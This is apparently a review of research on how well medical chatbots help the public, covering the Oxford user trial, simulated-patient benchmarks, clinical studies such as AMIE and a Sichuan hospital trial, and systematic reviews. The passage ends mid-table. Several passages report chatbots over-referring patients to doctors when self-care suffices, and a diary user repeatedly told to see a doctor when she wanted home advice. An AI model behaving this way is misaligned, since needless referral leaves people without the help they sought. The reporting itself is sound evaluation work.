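Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right disposition. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider in each case, and the team combined their lists into an answer key. An answer to the second question counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the key.

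Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 answers.

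### From the model's answer to the user's

The team also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions, with no participant involved. The table compares these results with those from the trial, all as percentages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Chatbot mentions one in conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
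| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| User chooses the right disposition | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with users, they did so in about 69% of cases, roughly 26 points lower. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in users' final answers, so users kept a relevant suggestion no more than about half the time.

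Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions more often than the other chatbots, but its users named fewer relevant conditions on average (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.43) than GPT-4o users did (0.42 to 0.54).

The control group did better than all three chatbot groups at naming conditions. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which suggests that 48% of the control group, or slightly fewer, named one. They were also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

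None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right level of care. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Chatbot users were worse than the other participants at naming conditions but about as good at deciding where to go for help, which probably matters more to a patient. Bean and colleagues write on the project's website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement, but that is true only of naming conditions. The result is still disappointing, since GPT-4o alone made the right decision about where to go about 20 percentage points more often than the people who used it.

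The figure of 34.5% is how often the people were right at the end. The chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, attributes the figure to the chatbots, reporting that they reach the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases when they deal with real people, and compares them to drugs that work in a test tube but not in patients. Adam Mahdi, whose Oxford laboratory ran the trial, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them.

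The GPT-4o group did worse than the control group at naming conditions, but they may not have noticed. After the trial, they were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### What went wrong in the conversations

To find out why users missed the right answers, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the 1,800 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of the 30, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, but the other nine did not.

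In one example, a participant with the gallstones scenario asked Command R+ about their pain but did not say where it was, how bad it was or how often it came. All three facts might have pointed to gallstones. The participant left them out despite having a written description to work from, presumably because they did not know these details mattered. In 1982, Belkin and colleagues made much the same point about people using search systems.

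The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term in the user's message ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other) that was not central to the case. One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number.

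The most worrying example comes from the case of the student with a headache, who has bleeding around the brain. Two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice for very similar messages, though they note that only the second user said the headache had come on suddenly. A sudden start is an important clue to a bleed, so the model had some reason to answer them differently. But the first user's symptoms could also have been meningitis, which was on the doctors' list, and lying down in a dark room is poor advice for that.

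The second loss came after the chatbot made its suggestions. Chatbots named an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the answer key. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were on the key. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

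The transcripts give some idea of how people chose. Two users seemed to treat the chatbot like a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the chatbot little room to suggest anything else. One held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, the user corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

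Thirty conversations are enough to show that these things happen but too few to say how often each of them does.

### Whether other tests could have predicted the results

To predict how a chatbot will do with the public, a developer would usually look at its exam scores and perhaps at how it does with simulated patients. Bean and colleagues checked whether either measure predicted this well.

The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions on the doctors' lists, and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' accuracy on the matching scenario. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their score for choosing the right level of care in 26. The exam scores and user scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions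 right while fewer than 20% of its users were right about the scenario.

The lack of correlation is not conclusive. There were only six MedQA questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, so a single question could move a score by 17 or 10 points, which could hide a moderate relationship. The comparison also mostly tests whether people do better on topics where a model scores well. With only three models, it cannot show whether users tend to do better with a model that has a higher overall MedQA score. It does show that users still got wrong answers on topics where the model scored high.

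In the second check, GPT-4o played the patient. The team adapted its instructions from those Johri and colleagues wrote for CRAFT-MD, and gave it the same scenarios and two questions as the human participants. It discussed each scenario ten times with each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right disposition in 57.3%, both well above the human results. Their choices also varied much less than those of people given the same scenario and chatbot. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose the wrong one.

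Bean and colleagues then tested whether the scenarios that were difficult for simulated patients were also difficult for people. They fitted a straight line to each model's results. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people also tended to score ten points higher on it. A slope of 0 would mean no relationship.

| Chatbot | Slope for disposition | Slope for naming conditions |
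|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for disposition are low partly because the simulated patients were nearly always unanimous. If their scores are either 0 or 100% while people's scores range from, say, 20% to 70%, the slope cannot be much above 0.5 even when both find the same scenarios hard. This does not explain the slopes for naming conditions, which are all slightly below zero. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide and a weak relationship is still possible, but nobody could use these simulations to predict which cases patients will find hard.

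One reason may be that a language model cannot really set aside its medical knowledge when instructed to. When a chatbot offers three possible conditions, GPT-4o is better equipped to recognise the right one than the human participants were.

Research outside medicine has found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people, and more capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large difference between real people and 24 simulated users in coding and writing tasks.

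These findings weaken the case for relying on simulated-patient benchmarks such as CRAFT-MD, MedRoundsQA and PatientAgentBench, but they do not show that the benchmarks rank models wrongly. The Oxford trial included only three models and one simple simulated patient, and the more varied patients in PatientAgentBench may be closer to real ones.

### How much of the drop comes from the design

Part of the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%, the trial's best-known result, may come from the scoring. An answer was marked correct if it named any condition on the key, so a longer list was more likely to be correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, but the main paper does not report how many the models listed when they worked alone.

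The effect could be large. Suppose that a model lists five conditions and that each has a 38.7% chance of being on the key, the same as for the users' answers. If the chances are independent, the list will include at least one correct condition

1 − (1 − 0.387)⁵ ≈ 0.91,

or 91% of the time. A model no more accurate than its users, condition for condition, could therefore have scored almost as well as these models did. Bean and colleagues defend the rule by pointing out that participants listed so few conditions that it was close to requiring a single correct answer. That is a good reply as far as the participants are concerned, but it does not cover the models.

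The results for disposition avoid this problem because the models and the participants both had to choose one of five options. The gap is smaller, at 56.3% for the models alone and about 43% for people using them, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3. This gap is probably a better estimate of how much performance drops when people use the models. The comparison with the control group does not depend on the models' lists.

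In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, an outside expert calls the comparison with the models alone somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the queries. The models in fact received only the scenario and the same two questions as the participants, but doctors had helped to write the scenario, and it was about as complete as an exam question. The 94.9% therefore measures what a model can do with a full description, which patients rarely provide.

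Participants were also acting out symptoms they did not have, and they did not have to live with the decision. Someone in real pain might try harder, or might panic and leave out more. A real patient can also answer questions that the scenario does not cover, such as whether the pain gets worse after eating. However, participants had an organised written account of the problem, while a patient has to put one together from memory. Because some of these differences could make the task easier and others harder, it is hard to say how the trial compares with seeking advice at home. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend moving to more realistic tests once models succeed on these.

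The trial used only ten scenarios, but all four groups had the same ten, so one unusually hard case could not by itself have made the chatbot users do worse than the control group. The choice of scenarios may have mattered more. The team deliberately chose common conditions with easily described symptoms, which NHS web pages explain well. The control group might have had more trouble with a rare disease, and Bean and colleagues accept that the results could differ for such diseases.

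The control group also reflects the internet of 2024, when few people saw AI-written summaries at the top of their search results. A control group recruited now would probably see many more of these summaries, which would make it harder to separate chatbot users from search engine users.

The models tested are also old. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the Oxford researchers reply that studies of patient triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. This only partly answers the objection, because a test like the one of ChatGPT Health involves no members of the public. It can show whether a newer model gives good advice, but not whether people would use that advice any better.

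Their paper's stronger argument is that gains on medical benchmarks may not reach users. The three models could already name a relevant condition almost every time when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge would have added little, at least on these ten cases. A newer model could still do better with the public if it asked better questions or explained more clearly which of its suggestions to take seriously. It could also choose dispositions more accurately, since the older models had plenty of room to improve there.

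### A symptom checker compared with ChatGPT

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) left out the conversation in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. In March 2024, they showed 600 people in Germany a medical case and asked whether it needed emergency care, a doctor or only self-care. The participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker (an app that recommends a level of care based on a person's symptoms), and answered again.

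The 27 cases came from real people who had written down their symptoms while deciding whether to get help, so they are closer to a patient's own message than the Oxford scenarios. The table shows the percentage of correct choices before and after participants saw the advice.

| Type of case | Ada, before | Ada, after | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 63.6 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 90.9 |
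| Doctor needed, not an emergency | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Self-care | 13.1 | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| All cases | 53.2 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 54.2 |

Ada's advice improved people's decisions, and ChatGPT's made no overall difference. Almost all of Ada's benefit came from cases that people could safely manage at home, which ChatGPT made people worse at recognising. Both seemed to help with emergencies, but these gains were not statistically significant. Judging from the percentages, only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case.

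The researchers had pasted the whole case into ChatGPT, so omissions by users cannot explain its result. Part of the explanation is that 83% of the ChatGPT group kept their first choice. Among those who changed, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less. In the Ada group, 32 chose more urgent care and 48 chose less.

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well people and software choose a level of care. The language models in these studies sent nearly everyone to a doctor. They were right in 94.1% of non-urgent cases that needed a doctor, compared with 70.8% for lay people. When self-care was enough, they were right in only 10.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for lay people. Models and lay people did about equally well with emergencies, at 66.7% and 67.9%.

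A model's average accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases. A model that always advised seeing a doctor would score very well on a test with few minor complaints, but it would not help people decide whether they need an appointment, which the review suggests is where they most need help.

Only four of the 19 studies covered language models, all early ones such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of those studies. Ada's success does not extend to symptom checkers in general either, since the accuracy of individual apps ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. In the German trial, Ada's advice was right for 19 of the 27 cases, and people who saw it were right nearly as often. But Ada had an advantage, because three researchers entered the symptoms separately and used the majority result. Patients using the app themselves might enter something different.

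Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people, mostly friends, relatives and acquaintances of the interviewers, who thought aloud as they used Ada or ChatGPT. Their comments may help explain why the Oxford participants chose so badly among the chatbots' suggestions. One person was fairly sure that a case was not urgent but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. Others decided to see a doctor quickly because there were too many possibilities to sort out. Participants liked that Ada gave numbers, such as a condition affecting 4 out of 100 people with those symptoms, and one complained that ChatGPT did not.

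### Chatbots that ask first

If many users leave out facts that matter, a chatbot might recover some of them by asking. Sayres and colleagues tried to build such a chatbot, the Wayfinding AI. Ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, while the Wayfinding AI asked specific questions in 87.7% of its own. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with Gemini, and users spent much more of the Wayfinding AI conversations answering questions.

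An earlier version also asked questions, but they came in the middle or at the end of long replies, and only one of ten participants answered any directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The first prototypes gave shorter replies, and nearly everyone answered their questions. A model judge that gives credit for a well-chosen question would have scored the two designs about the same.

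Sayres and colleagues measured how satisfied people were, so their study does not show that the gap between models and their users gets smaller. There was no answer key because everyone asked about a health concern of their own, and the instructions told participants not to treat the replies as advice or act on them. The satisfaction results were mixed, since people rated the Wayfinding AI higher but had no clear preference about which chatbot they would use next time.

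In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), online participants acted out health scenarios with widely used models over several turns. The models' weaknesses in structuring the conversation and responding sensitively became more apparent as it went on.

Asking for context would also not directly address the second and larger loss in the Oxford trial, which occurred when users were given a relevant suggestion but did not use it. To address this, a chatbot would have to make clear which possibility matters most and what to do about it. Kerstin Denecke of the Bern University of Applied Sciences, also quoted by heise online, thinks a medical chatbot should take a structured history and judge how urgent the problem is, but not attempt a diagnosis. Researchers could test that idea by rerunning the ten Oxford scenarios with two versions of a current model, one that lists possible conditions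 and one that asks questions and then recommends a single level of care.

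## Studies of patients in real care

The people in the Oxford trial acted out symptoms they had read about, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance. When people ask about their own problems, researchers have to wait for a doctor's diagnosis or see what happens at the next appointment. Studies of real patients are therefore slow and messy, but they can measure things that question sets can't, such as whether a chatbot's advice changes what a doctor prescribes.

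### Everyday symptoms and later diagnoses

Breda and colleagues used SymptomAI, the experimental agent in the Fitbit app, to test whether a chatbot makes better diagnoses when it asks questions first. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions with different instructions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two asked the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when a symptom started, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse. The other two chose their own questions.

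After the conversation, users could report a diagnosis from a doctor or other professional. Those who had not yet seen one got a reminder two weeks later. SymptomAI's answer counted as correct if its list of five possible conditions included the reported diagnosis.

The four versions that interviewed the user were each more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average. The versions that used textbook questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. An exam score would probably not have predicted the benefit of interviewing the user.

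The team also compared SymptomAI with three family doctors, using 517 of the conversations. For each conversation, two of the doctors read the transcript without SymptomAI's suggestions, and each wrote their own list of five conditions. The third doctor ranked all three lists without knowing who had written them. SymptomAI's list came first in more than half of the cases, compared with the one in three expected by chance, and was more likely than the doctors' lists to include the reported diagnosis. However, the doctors could not question or examine the patient, or look anything up. The result shows that SymptomAI is good at drawing conclusions from a transcript, which is only part of a doctor's job.

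Before calculating accuracy, the team removed conversations in which the user had written fewer than ten words and those that Gemini classified as impossible to assess. The results therefore leave out many of the people who said too little, who are the most likely to get poor advice. If the user-led version had more of these conversations, the filter made that version look better than it was, and the benefit of asking questions could be larger than the results show.

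The reported diagnoses are another weak point. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users (9%) gave a usable one, and some of these users may have misremembered what the doctor said. Some already had a diagnosis when they opened the app, and someone who knows they have gout may describe their toe in a way that points to gout. Those who saw a doctor afterwards had already read SymptomAI's list and may have mentioned it at the appointment.

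### A supervised system in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) studied AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults discussed their problem with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The researchers had access to the patients' medical records, so they did not have to rely on what patients remembered.

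AMIE asks about the main complaint and then takes a history, choosing its questions according to the likely diagnoses. It summarises the history so that the patient can correct it, and only then suggests possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The research team sent the doctor the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen and could stop it if someone was in immediate danger, if AMIE caused significant distress, if its advice might do harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 conversations needed to be stopped. This is encouraging, but with so few conversations, the true rate of those that would need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

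The supervisors stepped in three times without stopping the conversation. Once they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once they explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third time they corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. They also spoke to every patient afterwards to clear up any errors. The study therefore cannot show what patients would have done if they had received only AMIE's advice.

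The AMIE study also provides little evidence about the most dangerous cases. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the team excluded people who were pregnant or had mental health complaints. Two patients were found to belong to these excluded groups only after they started talking to AMIE, because the reason recorded for their appointment was not what they really wanted to discuss. Taylor's librarians saw the same mismatch between people's opening questions and what they really wanted to know, and exam questions do not test for it.

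Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had attended and decided on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's first suggestion matched this diagnosis in 56% of cases, and one of its first three matched in 75%. The study's headline figure of 90% counts a match anywhere in a list of up to seven suggestions.

In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a doctor's judgement, with no confirming test. The clinic's doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, so the suggestions may have influenced the diagnoses that reviewers later found in the records. But AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test, so this influence is unlikely to explain most of the agreement.

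The study had no comparison group of patients who saw the doctor without using AMIE first, so it does not show whether talking to AMIE improved anyone's care. It did compare AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the doctors who saw the same patients. Physicians who did not know which were AMIE's found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's results are impressive because it had only its conversation with the patient, while the doctors could read that conversation, examine the patient and consult the medical record.

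Doctors returned surveys for 60 appointments and had read AMIE's material before 44 of them. They found it helpful in 75% of those 44 cases, and in 57% they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. A trial that randomly assigned some patients to an ordinary appointment could test whether those changes were improvements.

Real patients were also less enthusiastic about AMIE than the actors who had played patients in earlier studies. Fewer than half thought it was honest and trustworthy or that it would keep their information confidential, although most would be happy to use it again. An actor with an invented illness has no private information to protect, so tests with actors or simulated patients are likely to miss concerns about confidentiality.

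### Preparing for an appointment

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison group, but that group used another chatbot, so the study cannot show whether preparing with AI is better than preparing without it.

All participants used Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Google Health app. The control version had only brief instructions, such as staying on health topics, avoiding diagnoses and keeping a summary for the appointment. The preparation agent followed a plan in which it asked about the patient's situation, explained what might happen at the appointment, answered general health questions and suggested topics to raise with the clinician. The team tested a standard and a concise version of the agent and combined the results.

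In surveys completed straight after the conversation, people who had used the agent said they felt prepared in 73.8% of responses, compared with 57.0% for the control. They were confident that they knew what to ask in 81.4% of responses, compared with 67.1% for the control. Three primary care doctors reviewed 272 completed conversations and rated 67.2% of the agent's as comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the control's. Safety ratings were similar, at 93.7% for the agent and 96.4% for the control.

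As in SymptomAI, giving the same model different instructions made a substantial difference. Feeling ready for an appointment is also a worthwhile outcome, but question sets do not measure it, since a multiple-choice answer does not prepare anyone to talk to a doctor. However, a patient can feel prepared and still forget to mention the most important symptom.

The team sent a survey two weeks later to find out what had happened at the appointments. Of the 95 people who responded, only 59 had seen a clinician in the meantime. In that group, 71.7% of the agent's users and 69.2% of the control's users had raised the topics they had prepared. The control figure represents 9 of 13 people, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

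The randomisation also offers less protection than it seems to. The team randomised 5,960 people, but only 1,656 started a conversation, and 802 remained in the analysis after exclusions. Among those, about 35% of the agent's conversations concerned a specialist appointment, compared with 23% of the control's. The advantages in feeling prepared and knowing what to ask persisted after the team adjusted for this and other differences, so the type of appointment probably does not explain them.

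Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the doctors' ratings and the patients' own. They conclude that satisfaction cannot stand in for clinical quality, which fits Afolabi and colleagues' results. A weak relationship could still exist, however, because Tan and colleagues looked only for correlations of at least moderate strength, and the doctors' ratings varied little, since they rated nearly all the conversations as safe and appropriate.

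### When a chatbot changes what doctors prescribe

The hospital trial in Sichuan gives the strongest evidence among these studies of how a chatbot affects care, because its comparison group had no access to one and the hospital recorded every patient's treatment.

Chen and colleagues randomised in two stages. They first divided 179 doctors into 117 whose patients might receive the chatbot and 62 whose patients would not. They then added a link to the chatbot to half of the first group's online appointments. Patients completed 5,828 visits with access and 5,838 without, all with doctors in the first group. The researchers used the second group to check whether seeing patients who had used AI changed how doctors treated their other patients, and found that it did not.

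The chatbot mentioned medicines in 58.9% of its replies, although patients mentioned them in only 11.4% of their messages. It added warnings to 87.6% of its references to antibiotics and 90.8% of those to traditional Chinese medicine, but when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time.

Offering the chatbot also reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 89%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 22%. A question-answering benchmark could measure how often a model recommends tests, but not whether doctors then order more of them.

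#### Being offered the chatbot and using it

The figure of 4.6 points is the effect of the offer, averaged over everyone who received the link, including the large majority who ignored it. Suppose that the hospital sends the link before 1,000 visits. Patients use it before about 170 of them, and there are 46 fewer visits with a prescription. If the link made no difference to the other 830 visits, all 46 must come from the 170, so

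effect of using the chatbot = −4.6 / 0.17 ≈ −27 percentage points.

The same calculation for tests gives 2.7 / 0.17, an increase of about 16 points. These larger figures are more relevant to a patient who is about to use the chatbot than to a hospital deciding whether to send out links, which needs the smaller figures because it cannot make patients open the links.

Comparing patients who used the chatbot with those who didn't could be misleading. Users were younger, more often employed and more often visiting for the first time, so doctors might have prescribed less for them anyway. The calculation avoids this problem because it relies on the chatbot being offered at random. Its result applies only to patients who would open such a link, and the effect could be quite different for an elderly farmer who would need persuading.

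A fall of 27 points (95% confidence interval about 19 to 34) is surprisingly large, given that most conversations ended after one reply. The estimate assumes that the offer affected only patients who used the chatbot. It would be too high if the offer also affected patients who never used it, for example because the hospital's message prompted them to think about their treatment. The effect of the offer does not depend on this assumption, so it is the safer result.

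The differences between doctors support the idea that patients brought the advice with them. Among doctors who considered patients' outside medical knowledge very helpful, the offer cut prescribing by about 10 points and raised testing by about 9. Among the rest, the changes were about 4 points and 1 point.

#### Whether the change was good for patients

Some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics, and offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits with an antibiotic prescription by 1.5 percentage points. But Chen and colleagues did not assess whether individual patients needed the drugs they went without, or whether the extra tests found anything useful. Patients who were offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, perhaps because they had recovered, gone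 elsewhere or given up. This result was only marginally significant, and total spending did not change significantly.

Patients' opinions were mixed. Among those offered the chatbot, 83.3% were very satisfied with their visit, compared with about 86% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In the chatbot group, 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those offered the chatbot were less likely to do so. Hospital records showed no meaningful difference in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests their doctors ordered, so the change in intentions may have had little practical effect. Of the chatbot users who responded, 84% called it very helpful.

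Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution about medicines to developers' fear of legal liability. They sent patients' opening messages to six other models, which recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions but recommended medicines without caution in only 10% to 56%. The wide range for medicines suggests that developers' choices matter, since the medical evidence was the same for all six models. It does not show what motivated those choices. A blood test usually carries less risk than an unsupervised course of antibiotics, so some of the difference between tests and medicines reflects reasonable caution.

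The table shows how many people or visits each of the four studies lost before it could measure its most informative outcome.

| Study | Started with | Used the AI | Outcome available for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breda and colleagues | 40,000 people enrolled | 13,917 | 1,228 people, reported diagnosis |
| Tan and colleagues | 5,960 people randomised | 1,656 | 59 responses, experience of the appointment |
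| Brodeur and colleagues | 140 people who agreed by phone | 100 | 98 people, final diagnosis |
| Chen and colleagues | 5,828 visits with an offer | 998 | 5,828 visits, prescriptions and tests |

Low uptake is least of a problem in the hospital trial, because the records also cover patients who never opened the link. The two studies in Google's apps relied on users to report the outcome voluntarily, and those who did may differ from those who didn't.

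None of the four studies measured whether patients' health improved. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains why this is difficult. Researchers can link some outcomes fairly clearly to a model's use, but more important ones, such as death rates, have many other causes. Prescriptions are a reasonable compromise, since a chatbot can plausibly affect them within a day. To find out whether fewer prescriptions led to more untreated infections, researchers would have to follow many patients for longer.

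### How one patient's questions change over four weeks

Most of these studies centre on a single appointment, but an illness can involve many. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients in China to keep a four-week diary of their use of language models and their contact with doctors. The patients had conditions ranging from kidney stones to breast cancer and could use any model they liked. Of their 587 entries about seeking advice, 478 involved only a model, 80 both a model and a clinician, and 29 only a clinician.

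Before an appointment, people mostly wanted to know what might be wrong and whether they needed a doctor. One woman with an inflamed ear went to hospital after two chatbots advised her to have it examined straight away. Eighteen of the 25 people said that a chatbot had helped them describe their symptoms more clearly or prepare in other ways. Another patient went to the dentist with three questions from a chatbot, about crown materials, chewing after the procedure and discolouration.

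After an appointment, the questions became more practical. A patient recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy asked every day about things such as food, sleep and exercise, and which symptoms were normal. Others asked how many eye drops to use or what a term in a report meant. These patients may already have a diagnosis and a treatment plan, so a model has little opportunity to use its skill at identifying diseases. They need advice that fits their doctor's instructions and their own situation. When the woman recovering from surgery felt dizzy, the model listed several possible causes, including anaemia. Her doctor blamed weakness from the surgery and a drop in blood pressure on standing, and told her to sit for three minutes before getting up.

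Some patients weighed a model's advice against their doctor's. A patient whose doctor had recommended red-light and ozone therapy decided to have only one round because of a model's warning that more could cause damage. She later discussed the decision with her doctor, who accepted it. Another patient's doctor wanted to schedule an operation that day, but she put it off so that she could discuss it with a model and her family. Cao and colleagues think this gives patients more control over their care but is also risky, because patients may not be able to tell when the model is wrong.

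A chatbot can also influence what a patient tells a doctor. The woman with the ear problem had read about the typical symptoms of a middle-ear infection in a chatbot's reply. When her doctor asked whether she was sure she had heard a popping sound, she said yes, and the doctor checked again and confirmed the infection. The chatbot may have helped her recognise a useful symptom. A wrong suggestion could also lead someone to report a symptom they would not otherwise have noticed, or to leave out a more important one.

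Diaries are good at revealing such situations, but they cannot show how common the situations are or whether the advice was correct, and nobody checked the advice systematically. The participants had an average age of 25, nearly all had a university degree, and all had used language models for health before. The team recruited 42 people, but seven dropped out and the team excluded ten whose entries were too brief or irrelevant. It paid $1.50 for each entry that reported a consultation and nothing for days without one, which may have encouraged people to ask more questions than usual.

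Even these keen users had complaints. One was repeatedly told to see a doctor when she wanted to know what to do at home, and another received long analyses that never reached a conclusion. A patient with a bad knee wrote on the third day that the model had forgotten what she asked the day before and often contradicted its earlier advice.

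## Using scores to choose or approve a system

Diary studies and hospital trials take months, and a newer model may replace the one being tested before they finish. So a hospital or company that wants to offer patients a chatbot has to rely mostly on existing evidence. Three systematic reviews have counted the types of evidence available.

### What researchers have tested

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) reviewed 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The most common task, in 44.5% of the studies, was showing medical knowledge, for example by answering licensing exam questions. Only 3.3% tested conversation. Almost all the studies measured accuracy, but only 4.6% considered the practical side of deploying a model, and 1.2% checked how well it handled uncertainty.

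A later and much larger review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), used language models to help sort 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. It found that 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. The two reviews covered different collections of studies and may have defined real data differently, so the rise from 5% to 23% does not prove that research has become more realistic. Both reviews would presumably count hospital notes as real patient data, although doctors rather than patients write them.

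Although communicating with patients and educating them made up 17% of the tasks, only 19 of the 4,609 studies were prospective randomised trials, which assign people to groups by chance and then follow what happens to them. Such trials could show whether a model helps patients. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample smaller than 30.

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, the review that Chouayfati and colleagues cite. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness, and that nobody can yet justify using these models without human oversight.

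The practice range combines different measures. The 60% on HealthBench is a share of rubric points, while the 46% on DiagnosisArena and 70% on MedAgentBench are success rates. The gap between the two ranges is therefore weak evidence for that conclusion. Experiments that withhold facts from the same cases are better evidence.

### Little sign of a regulator's approval

A buyer may not be able to rely on a regulator having already examined the evidence. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,016 medical devices with AI or machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. As of 2024, none used a large language model. People were already asking general chatbots about their health by then, so these systems were in wide use without that kind of review.

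The count is now two years old, but buyers still have no agreed standard to apply. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026), a review published in September, reports that standard approaches to evaluation and governance are "not yet consistently applied". In practice, much of the decision falls to whoever buys or builds the system, and their most detailed evidence often comes from its developer.

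### What developers publish

In September 2026, OpenAI published health scores for GPT-6 Astra and four of its earlier models, with and without an adjustment for length. On the original HealthBench, the adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters a reply runs above 2,000 and adds 2.99 points for every 500 below.

| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | Average length, characters | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
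|---|---|---|---|---|
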